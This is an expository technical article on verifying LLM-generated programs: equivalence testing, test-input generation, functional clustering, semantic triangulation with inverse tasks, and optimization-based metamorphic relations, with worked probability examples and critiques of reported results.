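Over seven rounds of training, Alice learned to write harder pairs, raising their average difficulty for an untrained Bob from 0.50 to 1.18, but Bob still judged about 88% of them correctly. After a round of training on his own correct answers, his accuracy rose from 87.6% to 91.3% on pairs made from programs in the training set, but only from 88.2% to 88.8% on pairs made from new programs.

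The gains were larger on some outside tests, with accuracy rising by up to 13.3 percentage points on EquiBench, a benchmark of program pairs in several languages. Bob improved most on Python pairs that differed in their algorithm or variable names. Bob's verdict is still a prediction rather than a proof, so a tester who relies on it is again trusting a model.

Proofs were much harder to obtain than counterexamples. In one version of the experiment, Poon and Miceli Barone asked for an equivalent program 96% of the time to balance the two kinds of training example. This suggests that an attempt at a different program was about 24 times as likely to produce a usable example as an attempt at an equivalent one. A version that asked only for different programs needed 40 starting programs, instead of 500, to collect about as much data. After comparing these versions, they conclude that the proofs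 were responsible for the improvement in reasoning, while the counterexamples mainly increased the amount of data.

### The state of automated verification

Poon and Miceli Barone chose Haskell partly because they think current tools can prove equivalence for languages such as Python and C++ only in trivial cases. Python programs can change shared data and usually do not declare their types, so a verifier must rule out more possibilities.

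The leading language models could solve nearly all of the HumanEval programming exercises, but in a 2025 study they managed to verify correct solutions with Nagini, a verifier for Python, in only 15% of cases. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* by Shefer and colleagues, as cited by Dai and colleagues.

Models have improved since then, so the share is probably higher now. Proofs about whole systems take much more work than proofs about exercises. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts about 20 person-years.

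The difficulty also depends on what the proof has to show. Verifying a solution to an exercise requires proving that it computes the right answer, while many security properties only exclude certain kinds of failure. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That property concerns one run at a time, and its meaning does not depend on what the program is for. To prove that q reverses p, a model would have to find invariants that describe what both programs compute.

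Limiting input size can also help when comparing two programs. If both always finish, they can in principle be compared on every input in a finite set, so undecidability is no longer an obstacle. Such a proof would still miss errors that appear only on larger inputs, such as a counter overflow.

In their experiments, Dai and colleagues tested the relations by running the programs rather than attempting proofs, because they considered verification of Python too unreliable for problems harder than HumanEval.

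## Checking a relation by running the programs

The relations in semantic triangulation must hold for every input. FWD-SINV, for example, requires that i ∈ q(p(i)) for every input i. A test checks this condition on a finite list of inputs. One failure on a valid input refutes the relation, while a pass shows only that the list contains no counterexample.

A pass is weaker evidence when counterexamples are rarer. The formula from Valentin and colleagues that gave 59 comparisons of programs also applies to independent random inputs. A test with 23 inputs has a 31% chance of missing a violation that affects 5% of inputs, and a 79% chance of missing one that affects 1%. These figures are only a rough guide if a language model writes the inputs, because those inputs are not random draws. The model may include special cases that random sampling would rarely hit, and leave out others.

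Some conditions also need a list of outputs. For example, the third condition of FWD-SINV compares the sets that q returns for different outputs. The easiest way to get outputs is to run p, but p may not return all the outputs needed. In the earlier example of a squaring program that returns 5 instead of 4, only comparing q(4) with q(5) reveals the fault, and this p never returns 4. The tester has to get the 4 from another source, such as another sampled program.

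### Generating inputs without a reference solution

Dai and colleagues had a language model write the inputs, using prompts similar to those of EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. EvalPlus's prompts include a correct solution, but one is not available in practice, so Dai and colleagues used the problem description instead. They kept sampling until the inputs reached high coverage, meaning that the inputs ran most of a program's code. The table shows the quality of the inputs, with the values for the benchmark's own tests in parentheses.

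| Measure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 86.5% (86.9%) | 86.0% (85.8%) | 80.9% (81.0%) |
| Inputs that separate at least two programs | 76.4% (73.7%) | 63.8% (62.6%) | 59.2% (58.4%) |
| Valid inputs per program | 23 (37) | 24 (38) | 23 (39) |

The generated inputs were about as good as the official ones by the first two measures. But the official tests had around 60% more valid inputs and almost the same coverage, so coverage is a poor measure of what the extra inputs add. Weak inputs caused 15% of the tool's failures.

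Weak inputs would do the most harm on tasks where the code is also weak. Dai and colleagues therefore correlated the share of correct programs for each task with the two measures of input quality. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.30 for coverage and between −0.22 and −0.53 for the share of inputs that separate programs, so harder tasks did not have worse inputs by these measures. The second result is weak evidence, however, because most programs for an easy task may be correct, and even excellent inputs cannot separate programs that agree with one another.

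Inputs with high coverage can also miss real differences between programs. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) compared programs with a trusted reference on up to 1,000 inputs per pair. The inputs covered 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones, but missed 8% of the independently written programs that the benchmarks' tests had shown to differ from the reference. A reference also makes it easy to recognize valid inputs. Dristi and Dwyer accepted a generated input if the reference ran on it normally, and only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference fail.

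Without a reference, the tester needs another way to judge whether an input is valid. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), a model writes several programs that generate inputs and several others that check them against the task's constraints. An input is kept if at least 75% of the checkers accept it. This threshold compensates for isolated mistakes in the checkers, but not for a constraint that most of them get wrong.

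A simpler method is to read the parameter types from the function's signature and draw random values of those types. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) tests this method with a score that uses disagreement between sampled programs to predict whether the first one is wrong. With inputs made by altering the benchmark's examples, the score ranked a wrong program above a correct one 84% of the time for GPT-4o mini on LiveCodeBench, compared with 79% with random values.

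He and colleagues also found no measurable gain from using 1,000 inputs instead of 10 on a subset of 50 tasks. Their score depends on how often programs differ, which ten inputs can estimate roughly. Ten inputs may be too few for checking a relation, because a relation can fail on one rare input.

A tester can also search for differences deliberately. *BACE* (2026) shows a model two programs that have behaved identically so far, along with tests that both programs pass, and asks for a script that generates inputs on which they might differ. If the search finds no difference, that is probably better evidence that the programs are equivalent than agreement on inputs written beforehand.

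### Crashes, invalid inputs and incomplete lists

A crash may be the fault of the program or of the input, and as *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* points out, it is not easy to decide which. Dai and colleagues ask the model to write programs that check their own inputs and raise a ValueError, one of Python's standard exceptions, if an input is invalid. A program for Fibonacci numbers should do this when it receives a negative number. If a program has to list an infinite or very large set, the prompt tells it to return a manageable part and mark the list as incomplete. The tool then distinguishes three special outcomes:

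| Outcome | Cause | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Demonic | Any other crash, or a timeout | Rejects the pair of programs |
| Undefined | A ValueError | Depends on where it occurs |
| Angelic | A value is missing from a list marked as incomplete | Inconclusive, tolerated up to a limit |

If several of these occur in one check, demonic takes precedence over angelic, and angelic over undefined.

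Suppose the tester runs p on an input and then q on p's output. If p rejects the input as invalid, q has no input, and the tool treats the check as inconclusive. If p accepts the input but q rejects p's output, the check fails, because a correct inverse should accept anything a correct p returns. If both sides of an equation are undefined, they count as equal.

A "for every" condition passes if each check is either true or inconclusive, and fewer than one third are inconclusive. Dai and colleagues chose this threshold after a pilot study on MBPP. It allows up to seven inconclusive checks out of 24, but none when there are only two or three checks.

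The paper's example again uses the task "return i+1 or i+2". For the input −1, the enumerator lists 0 and 1, so ENUM-SINV requires −1 to be in both q(0) and q(1). With a complete inverse, these sets are {−1, −2} and {0, −1}. Both contain −1, so the condition holds for this input.

Now suppose the model treats listing every input as impractical, and writes an inverse that returns only the largest one, o−1, and marks the list as incomplete. Then q(0) is {−1}, which contains −1, so the first check is still true. But q(1) is {0}, and the missing −1 might belong to the unlisted part, so the second check is inconclusive. The tool rejects the pair because half of the checks are inconclusive, which exceeds the limit of one third.

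Everything this inverse lists is correct, so rejecting it may mean the tool misses a good match. But some limit is necessary, because without one, an inverse that always returned an empty list marked as incomplete would never fail a membership test.

### What a lenient rule can let through

Dai and colleagues use the same rules to decide whether two programs for one task are equivalent. If one program rejects an input as invalid and the other returns a value, the tool does not count this as a difference. Correct programs that differ only in how they handle invalid inputs therefore still count as equivalent.

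This would help in a case that He and colleagues describe. The task is to replace every digit of each number in a list with that number's largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555, and then add up the results. Eight of ten sampled programs replace the minus sign of a negative number as if it were a digit, turning −23 into 333. The other two crash. If the task is meant only for positive numbers, this difference doesn't matter.

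The two programs crash with a ValueError that Python raises automatically when a program tries to convert a minus sign into a number, not one raised by an input check. Valid input can trigger the same exception. A program that converts "1,200" without first removing the comma also stops with a ValueError, and a rule based on the exception type will misclassify this bug as a deliberate rejection.

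Lenient comparisons can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose that on one input, program A returns the right answer, program B returns a wrong one and program C raises a ValueError. If all three agree on the other inputs, C counts as equivalent to both A and B, although A and B are not equivalent.

The lenient treatment applied in 42.4% of the equivalence checks in the experiments. Dai and colleagues argue that it does not inflate the number of matches. Programs were judged equivalent in only 19.1% of the checks that involved a failing program, compared with 32.6% of all checks. They explain that programs that fail on some inputs are more likely to be wrong, and so tend to disagree with other programs on the remaining inputs.

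These figures do not show how many verdicts depended on leniency. If the 42.4% are the same checks as those involving a failing program, then 8.1% of all checks (0.424 × 19.1%) were lenient and ended in equivalence, which would be a quarter of all equivalence verdicts. Repeating the experiment with a strict rule would show how many of those verdicts matched a wrong program with a correct one.

Other researchers have handled failures differently:

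| Source | Rule |
|---|---|
| *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* | Discard an input that crashes the program; reject the program if valid inputs repeatedly cannot be found |
| Dristi and Dwyer | Two failures on the same input count as agreement |
| He and colleagues | When comparing groups of programs, the same error counts as 0.6 of a disagreement and different errors as 0.8 |
| *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* | Remove every program that gives an empty output on any input |

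Discarding inputs that cause crashes can hide a program's failure on a rare but valid input. Removing every program with an empty output avoids this, but then a single invalid input that the checkers miss can eliminate correct programs.

### Functional clustering

The simplest relation to check by execution is semantic equivalence. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, use it to decide whether to trust a model's code at all. Since no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs, they settle for agreement on a finite set of tests:

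1. Sample n programs for the task.
2. Ask a model for m test inputs, without expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input, and group the programs whose outputs are all identical.
4. If the largest group contains at least a share τ of the programs, return any program from it. Otherwise, return nothing.

Two things can go wrong with the estimate of a group's size. The tests may fail to separate two different programs, which happens with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ if they differ on a share δ of inputs. The sample of programs may also be unrepresentative. Let C be the probability that a newly sampled program shows a particular behaviour. If C is below τ, the probability that this behaviour still reaches the share τ among n programs is at most

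exp(−nD), where D = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C)).

For n = 100, τ = 0.6 and C = 0.4, D is 0.081 and the bound is about 0.0003. Ravuri and Amarasinghe give a bound of about one in a million for the same gap of 0.2 between τ and C. They assume a D of 0.14, which is roughly right for shares of 0.3 and 0.1 but too high for shares near 0.5.

The bounds assume that the programs are independent samples and that the test inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In the experiments, the prompt asked for a comprehensive list of inputs, so the second assumption did not strictly hold. The bound on group size also assumes that the behaviour was chosen in advance. Picking the largest of several groups afterwards makes it more likely that the chosen group is large by chance.

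Even if all these assumptions hold, the bounds only concern how common a behaviour is. To conclude that a common behaviour is correct, Ravuri and Amarasinghe assume that each task has one correct output per input, and that correct programs form one group while incorrect ones are spread over many small groups. Codeforces problem 1999D violates both assumptions. GPT-4o's most common behaviour on it had a probability of 0.23 and was wrong. With a threshold of 0.2, sampling more programs would only make the method more likely to return that wrong behaviour.

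Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested the method on LiveCodeBench with 50 programs per task from each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. They excluded seven tasks with several valid outputs, which left 212. With the threshold set for a 2% error rate, the method answered 36.8% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors but answered only 15.6%. They chose both thresholds using the correct answers to the same tasks, so the error rates could be higher on new ones. Zero errors in 33 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%.

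On HumanEval, four wrong programs came from groups above the threshold. Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced all four to misread descriptions, and the model solved each task after they added a clarification. One task was to evaluate an expression built from a list of numbers and a list of operators, and the clarification was to follow the usual order of operations. For 2 + 3 × 4 − 5, that gives 9, while evaluating from left to right gives 15. Programs that share such a misreading give the same output on every input, so more test inputs cannot separate them.

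## How much agreement on a different task tells us

Functional clustering accepts a behaviour because many sampled programs share it. This works badly when a model makes the same mistake more often than it produces the correct solution. Dai and colleagues argue that agreement between solutions to two different tasks is better evidence, and they support this with a theorem and an experiment. The theorem depends on assumptions that inverse tasks do not meet, so the experiment is the main evidence for the method.

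### Why repeated sampling rewards common mistakes

Suppose a model solves an exact task with probability 0.3 and otherwise makes one of three mistakes, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Programs with the same mistake behave identically. If a tester samples two programs, both are correct with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and both contain the same mistake with probability 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.21. When the two programs agree, the probability that they are correct is therefore

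0.09 / (0.09 + 0.21) = 0.30.

The first program already had a 0.3 chance of being correct, so the agreement adds no information. In general, let πᵢ be the probability of behaviour i, and π_c the probability of the correct one. Then

P(correct | agreement) = π_c² / Σ πᵢ².

Agreement between two sampled programs raises the probability that they are correct above π_c only if π_c is larger than Σ πᵢ², the probability that two sampled programs agree. Squaring favours common mistakes, since a mistake that is twice as probable is four times as likely to occur twice. On Codeforces problem 1999D, correct programs had a probability of 0.07 and the most common bug 0.23. Two sampled programs are then about 11 times as likely to share that bug as to both be correct, so if they agree, the probability that they are correct is at most 8.5%.

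Sampling more programs makes a vote less likely to succeed here. In the first example, the correct group outnumbers the group whose probability is 0.4 by luck about 20% of the time with 30 programs, but only about 6% of the time with 150.

Votes among different models have a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although a tester without an answer key would not have known which model was best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this does not show knowledge of the law, because on a four-option test, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

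### Pairing common mistakes with rare ones

Now suppose the second program solves a different task, and a one-to-one relation connects the two. Correct programs still match correct programs. If the model is as good at the new task and its mistakes have the same three probabilities, the result depends on which mistakes match. Let 0.4 pair with 0.1, 0.2 with 0.4, and 0.1 with 0.2. Two wrong programs then match with probability

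0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.14,

and a match means that the programs are correct with probability 0.09 / 0.23, or about 0.39. Matches have become rarer, falling from 30% to 23% of pairs, but only matches between wrong programs have disappeared.

The rearrangement inequality explains why this pairing helps. If σ is any way of reordering the probabilities, then

Σ πᵢ² ≥ Σ πᵢπ_σ(i),

because the difference between the two sides is ½ Σ (πᵢ − π_σ(i))², which cannot be negative. In the example it is 0.07, the amount by which the probability of matching mistakes fell. Sampling the same task twice pairs every mistake with itself, which is the worst arrangement possible.

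Reordering alone can raise the chance of correctness to at most 0.43, by swapping 0.4 with 0.1 and leaving 0.2 in place. A larger gain requires mistakes on the new task that match none of the model's answers to the original.

### The theorem

Let the model write programs p and q for a task d, and a program q′ for the transformed task τ(d). Dai and colleagues prove that there is a transformation τ and a relation φ for which

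E[ P(p is correct | φ(p, q′)) − P(p is correct | p ≡ q) ] > 0.

The symbol E stands for the average over all tasks, with equal weight on each. On average, then, a match with a solution to the new task is better evidence than agreement with another solution to the same task, though it may be worse evidence for some individual tasks. The first version of the theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. Every description has one clear meaning and permits one correct output per input.
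2. Programs are functions from inputs to outputs. They all use the same kinds of input and output, and have a finite number of different behaviours.
3. For every task there is another, with a different meaning, that the model cannot tell apart from it, so the model writes each program with exactly the same probability for both. The model does not treat all tasks alike, however.
4. For any given task, no two wrong behaviours are equally probable.
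5. The model is equally likely to solve each of the tasks that it confuses.

Dai and colleagues call a model that meets the third assumption a stochastic parrot, a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Dai and colleagues' proof builds τ by swapping tasks that the model confuses.

For example, suppose four tasks each ask for a list of the whole numbers from a to b. One task includes both end points, one neither, one only a, and one only b. Suppose also that a weak model cannot tell the "both" task from the "neither" task. For either one, it writes a program that includes both end points with probability 0.2, neither with 0.2, only a with 0.5 (as Python's `range(a, b)` does) and only b with 0.1. It cannot tell the other two tasks apart either.

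The transformation swaps "both" with "neither" and "only a" with "only b". The relation φ requires each end point to appear in exactly one of the two lists. If the original task asks for both end points and the tester samples it twice, answers that agree are correct with probability 0.04 / 0.34, or 12%. If the tester uses the transformed task for the second sample, the most common mistake agrees only with the rarest one, so the probability rises to 0.04 / 0.18, or 22%.

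### What the proof leaves open

The example also shows a limit of the theorem. If the first program omits both end points and the second includes both, they match although each is wrong for its task. This pair is exactly as likely as the correct pair, because the model does not distinguish between the two tasks. So when the programs match, the probability that they are correct is at most one half. The same limit applies, on average, to every group of tasks that the model confuses.

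The fifth assumption is even more restrictive, because if two confused tasks have different solutions and the model produces both equally often, it cannot solve either task more than half the time. Wang and Zhu found in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 85% of the HumanEval tasks, so this version of the theorem does not apply to that model.

Dai and colleagues give a second version that lets the probabilities of correct solutions vary. For each group of confused tasks, let C be the behaviours that are correct for at least one task in the group, and B all the others. The new assumption is that some transformation satisfies

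Σ_C (π_c − π_σ(c))² / Σ_C π_c² < Σ_B (π_b − π_σ(b))² / Σ_B π_b².

The inequality requires that exchanging the tasks change the probabilities of correct solutions proportionally less than those of errors. Dai and colleagues consider this plausible for a well-trained model. But their derivation also works in reverse, so within each group the inequality holds exactly when the average gain is positive. The second theorem is therefore a precise criterion for when triangulation works, and experiments are needed to determine whether real models meet it.

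Neither version covers the inverse tasks used in practice. The proof swaps tasks that the model cannot distinguish, but the model will usually distinguish a request for the distance between two nodes from a request for all pairs of nodes at a given distance. The hope is that it then writes different code with different mistakes. The two programs also take different kinds of input, while the second assumption requires the same kind.

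Noticing the change is not enough, though. In an off-by-one version of a task, each mistake can be as likely as it was in the original, and two answers with the same mistake can still match, as they do in repeated sampling.

A simpler calculation covers all these cases. Let c be the probability of solving the original task, c′ the probability of solving the new one, and w the probability that two wrong programs match. If the relation is one-to-one and pairs the correct solutions, then

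P(correct | match) = cc′ / (cc′ + w).

This doesn't require a theory of how a model confuses tasks. In the table, the original task is the one from the first example, where c is 0.3, and the second task varies.

| Second task | c′ | w | Pairs that match | Correct if they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task again | 0.3 | 0.21 | 30% | 30% |
| Equally hard, mistakes paired differently | 0.3 | 0.14 | 23% | 39% |
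| Harder, few matching mistakes | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4% | 75% |
| Harder, common matching mistakes | 0.1 | 0.18 | 21% | 14% |

A harder second task can therefore be very useful or misleading. When c′ is 0.1, it beats repeated sampling only if w is below 0.07. Dai and colleagues relaxed the fifth assumption because they observed that changing a task's meaning can make it harder.

### Does the second task really break the correlation?

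Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 31 inexact tasks from CodeElo. They set the temperature to 1 because the tasks are hard. On many of them, none of 100 sampled programs was correct.

They sampled 30 programs per task. To choose this number, they measured how evenly GPT-4o's programs were spread over different behaviours, using semantic entropy, −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ. The entropy rose from 1.22 with five programs to 2.23 with 30, and much more slowly after that. Rare behaviours were probably still missing from many sets of 30.

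Of the alternatives they compared, only the inverse tasks both require code that is unlike the original program and have a one-to-one relation with it.

| What the program has to agree with | Different algorithm | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| Another program for the same task | No | Yes |
| A program for the task in Chinese | No | Yes |
| A program for an off-by-one version | No | Yes |
| Tests written by the model | Not classified | No |
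| A postcondition written by the model | Yes | No |
| A program for an inverse task | Yes | Yes |

Every kind of agreement raised the probability that a program was correct, but agreement on the Chinese and off-by-one versions raised it only a little. This fits the idea that the model repeats its mistakes when the algorithm stays the same. The inverse tasks helped most. Dai and colleagues report an average gain of 16% over the strongest alternative across the three models, with smaller gains for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini than for GPT-4o.

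Postconditions were the strongest alternative for GPT-4o. The next table gives each relation's gain over postconditions in percentage points, with intervals from randomly resampling the tasks 10,000 times.

| Relation | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ENUM-SINV (all outputs against all inputs) | 16.7 | 9.9 to 23.0 |
| FWD-INV (plain inverse) | 15.9 | 3.7 to 22.7 |
| FWD-SINV (set-valued inverse) | 14.0 | 9.0 to 18.7 |

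All three intervals exclude zero. The plain inverse has the widest interval, probably because few programming tasks have a plain inverse, so there were fewer matches to count.

Dai and colleagues take the gap between the inverse tasks and the two trivial changes as evidence that inversion separates a model's mistakes. Problem 1999D also supports the idea that errors are correlated, as does Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture share more of their errors. This evidence supports the general idea but not the theorem's specific assumptions. The results can be explained without exact ties between confused tasks. A more direct test would be to take the most common bug on each task, work out which inverse program matches it, and count how often the model writes that program.

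### Choosing a program or abstaining

A high probability of correctness after a match would be of little use if matches occurred only on tasks the model nearly always solves. Dai and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method chooses one program from the sample. A method may abstain, and should if none of the sampled programs is correct.

Their tool, Just-Tri-It, combines many individual matches into one choice using RANSAC, a procedure that an earlier method, *CodeT*, had applied to programs and tests. It searches for a group of programs that all agree with the same group of witnesses, where a witness is a test, a postcondition or a program for another task. A group's score is its number of programs multiplied by its number of witnesses. Three programs that match four inverse programs score 12 and beat ten programs that match only one, so a correct program can win even if a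 wrong one is more common.

The closest competitor was majority voting that abstains unless at least half of the programs behave identically. Dai and colleagues used three main measures:

- reliable accuracy, the share of returned programs that are correct
- overall accuracy, the share of tasks on which the method either returns a correct program or abstains because there is none
- abstention F1, which combines how often an abstention is justified with how often the method abstains instead of returning a wrong program

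Just-Tri-It's reliable accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher than majority voting's (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 12.6), and its abstention F1 was 0.094 higher (0.032 to 0.156). With GPT-4o, it found correct programs for five LiveCodeBench tasks on which majority voting abstained.

Just-Tri-It abstained more often, which may explain part of its gain in reliable accuracy. Raising the threshold for majority voting can also make it more reliable, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe did when they accepted fewer answers in return for fewer errors. Dai and colleagues found a threshold of one half too permissive on LiveCodeBench and too strict on CodeElo. A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold until both methods answered the same number of tasks.

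Caution also has a drawback on tasks the model can solve. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, majority voting had higher overall accuracy (73.1%) than Just-Tri-It (69.6%).

### Tasks with several correct answers

Voting has another weakness on inexact tasks, because correct programs may split into several groups. If two correct behaviours each have a probability of 0.3 and one mistake has a probability of 0.4, the mistake wins the vote although 60% of the programs are correct. A rule that requires a majority would abstain. Just-Tri-It can avoid both outcomes because it checks programs against an enumerator instead of counting votes.

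Dai and colleagues conclude that theirs is the only method that consistently handles such tasks. But they had only 31 of these tasks, and the comparison on them was not statistically significant. For a single model, a standard sign test would reach significance only if one method succeeded on at least six tasks where the other failed, with no task going the other way. With 31 tasks, that is a difference of at least 19 percentage points.

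The advantage on inexact tasks is therefore plausible but unproven. The theorem adds no support, because it assumes that every task has one correct solution.

### Removing the one-to-one conditions

Dai and colleagues ran an ablation to see how much the conditions that make their relations one-to-one contribute to their method. One such condition is that an inverse program must return different results for different inputs. When they removed these conditions, the probability of correctness after a match fell by 23% on average, and reliable accuracy fell by 16%.

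Without the one-to-one conditions, inverse tasks resemble postconditions because the code is different but one witness can accept several behaviours. The 23% drop is larger than the full method's 16% lead over its strongest competitor. If both figures are in percentage points, most or all of that lead came from the one-to-one conditions. Together with the poor results for Chinese and off-by-one prompts, this suggests that both a different algorithm and a strict relation are needed.

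Each relation contributed correct selections that the others missed, and FWD-SINV contributed the most. It also has the fewest requirements for an exact task, since it needs only one additional program and allows several inputs to share an output.

A tester can also obtain different code without changing the task. Dai and colleagues regard *ALGO*, a method from 2023, as a special case of triangulation. In it, a model writes a slow program that searches through all possible answers, and the tester compares it with a fast one. Both programs should return the same output, so the relation is semantic equivalence and the tester doesn't have to invert anything. For shortest paths in a small graph, the slow program could try every route.

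### Where the tool failed

In 34% of the failures that Dai and colleagues examined, the tool selected a wrong program, and in the other 66% it missed a correct program that was in the sample. Missing a correct program is usually less harmful, because the tester knows that the question is still open.

Bad rewrites caused 17% of the failures, and weak test inputs caused 15%. Wrong programs often matched because the inverse program reused a solution to the original task.

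The probabilities from the first example show how much such reuse can weaken the test. If every inverse program contained a freshly sampled solution to the original task, mistakes would have the same probabilities as before, and each would match the same mistake in the original solutions. A solution that passed the agreement check would again be correct with probability 0.30. If only half of the inverse programs contained such a solution and the other half had the favourable pairing, the probability would be 0.34 instead of 0.39, so about half of the gain would be lost.

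A method that needs several correct solutions at once can be expected to miss some programs. For an inexact task, the sample must contain a correct program for the original task, a correct enumerator and a correct inverse. Suppose the model solves each with probability 0.07, and the tool draws 30 programs for each. The chance of drawing at least one correct program is 89% for any one task, but only 70% for all three. Even with perfect rewrites and perfect test inputs, the tool would miss about 30% of such cases.

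### Time and tokens

Writing and checking programs for additional tasks takes more time and tokens. Dai and colleagues write that Just-Tri-It takes 2.5 times as long as simple voting and uses 4.9 times as many tokens. Those ratios match the table of time and token use in an earlier version of the paper, but the table in the latest version implies roughly 3 to 6 times the time and 4 to 13 times the tokens. The stated increase over generating postconditions is smaller, at 1.5 times the time and 2.1 times the tokens.

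A tester could instead use the same number of tokens to draw more samples of the original task. With 4.9 times the tokens, the tester could generate almost 150 programs instead of 30. This would help on tasks where the correct behaviour is already the most common but the sample is too small to show it. It would not help on a task like 1999D. The tester does not know in advance which kind of task it is, so it might be sensible to vote first and use triangulation when no clear majority emerges. This would still accept common mistakes that have a clear majority, which are the most dangerous ones.

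### Newer models

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Later studies use related ideas but do not repeat the comparison. *ExeCRE* (2026) scores programs by how their outputs agree across many varied inputs, and uses the scores to guide the model as it corrects its own code. All the programs attempt the same task, so a mistake they share can still look reliable.

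*A2RBench* (2026) has one model write puzzle rules as code, each with a function f and an inverse g, and keeps a rule only if g(f(x)) returns x. According to the paper, this check caught faulty logic and programming bugs. Requested code is harder to check this way because it must do what the user asked. In the benchmark, f defines the puzzle, so a rule that differs from what the model intended can still make a good puzzle.

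Repeating the experiment on current models would also require harder tasks. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed nearly all the tests on 12 short programming tasks. When almost every program is correct, any kind of agreement looks reliable, and there are few errors on which to compare methods.

On harder tasks, the advantage of triangulation could grow or shrink. Kim and colleagues conclude that models converge on the same errors as they become more accurate, which makes agreement on a single task less informative. A stronger model is also more likely to solve the inverse task, so the tool should miss fewer correct programs. But a stronger model may also more often build the inverse from a solution to the original task, and then both programs will contain the same mistake.

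## Relations derived from optimization theory

Optimization tasks are often hard to invert, but mathematicians have proved many theorems about how the best solution to an optimization problem changes when the problem's data change. A tester can use these theorems as metamorphic relations. Testers have taken relations from mathematics since metamorphic testing began. One example Chen and colleagues gave in 1998 is a program that solves systems of linear equations, which must return the same solution if the tester swaps two of the equations.

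Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test the formulations that language models write for word problems. Suppose a company has to deliver at least 200 packages. A van carries 8 packages per trip, each trip costs $10, and at most 30 trips are possible. If v is the number of trips, the formulation is

minimize 10v subject to 8v ≥ 200 and v ≤ 30.

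The cost, 10v, is the objective, and the two conditions are the constraints. This is a linear program because the objective and constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results. It would be an integer program if v also had to be a whole number. Software called a solver finds the best plan, here 25 trips for $250.

A wrong formulation often runs without errors. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 190 retail planning problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote solvable formulations for 91.1% of them, but the optimal value was correct for only 0.5%.

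Even a known optimal value is an imperfect test of whether a formulation is correct. Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025) point out in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* that expressing profits in another currency changes the optimal value but not the best plan. A formulation with a wrong constraint can also have the right optimum for one set of prices and the wrong one for another.

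### A role for every number

Li and Hai first label each number in the word problem as a capacity (an upper limit), a requirement (a minimum), a rate (how much one unit of an activity uses or supplies), a cost, a reward or a share of a total. In the example, 30 is a capacity, 200 a requirement, 8 a rate and 10 a cost. The tester also records which activity each number belongs to, and whether the goal is to minimize or maximize. Labeling is much easier than writing the formulation, because phrases such as "at least" and "per trip" usually show which label applies.

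A formulation is faithful to the roles if each number appears only in the position its role requires. For instance, a requirement must be the right-hand side of a single "at least" constraint. To test a formulation, Li and Hai change one or more numbers, solve it again and check whether the optimal value responds as the roles imply.

The simplest tests check whether the lowest cost moves in the right direction when an input changes. Raising a requirement rules out some plans and adds none, so the lowest cost cannot fall. Raising a capacity does the opposite, so the lowest cost cannot rise. Raising a price makes no plan cheaper, because the number of trips is never negative. These arguments also hold for integer programs.

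Suppose the language model reverses the second constraint and writes v ≥ 30. The lowest cost is then $300, and it rises to $400 if the tester raises the capacity from 30 to 40. Additional capacity cannot make the best plan more expensive, so the formulation is wrong.

### What duality adds

Duality is a way of deriving limits on the optimal value from the constraints. Let R be the number of packages. Multiplying 8v ≥ R by 1.25 gives 10v ≥ 1.25R, so no plan can cost less than 1.25R. Multiplying by 1.25 + t instead, for any t ≥ 0, gives

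10v + 8tv ≥ 1.25R + tR.

Since v is at most 30, 8tv is at most 240t, and therefore

10v ≥ 1.25R + t(R − 240).

For each t, the right-hand side is a straight line in R that the cost cannot go below. By the strong duality theorem, the highest of these lower bounds equals the lowest cost whenever an optimal plan exists. The lowest cost at each R is therefore the highest of many straight lines, so its graph can bend upwards but not downwards.

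This theorem gives a test of curvature. The cost of delivering 200 packages must not exceed the average of the costs for 160 and 240. In the example, the cost and the average are both $250. The theorem does not hold for integer programs, so Li and Hai drop any whole-number conditions before running the test.

When R is above 240, the formula's lower bound on cost grows without limit as t increases, so the problem is infeasible. This is expected, since 30 trips can carry only 240 packages.

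Three other tests use extreme values or change several numbers at once. Suppose the company can also use trucks, which cost $30 per trip and carry 20 packages, and neither vehicle has a trip limit.

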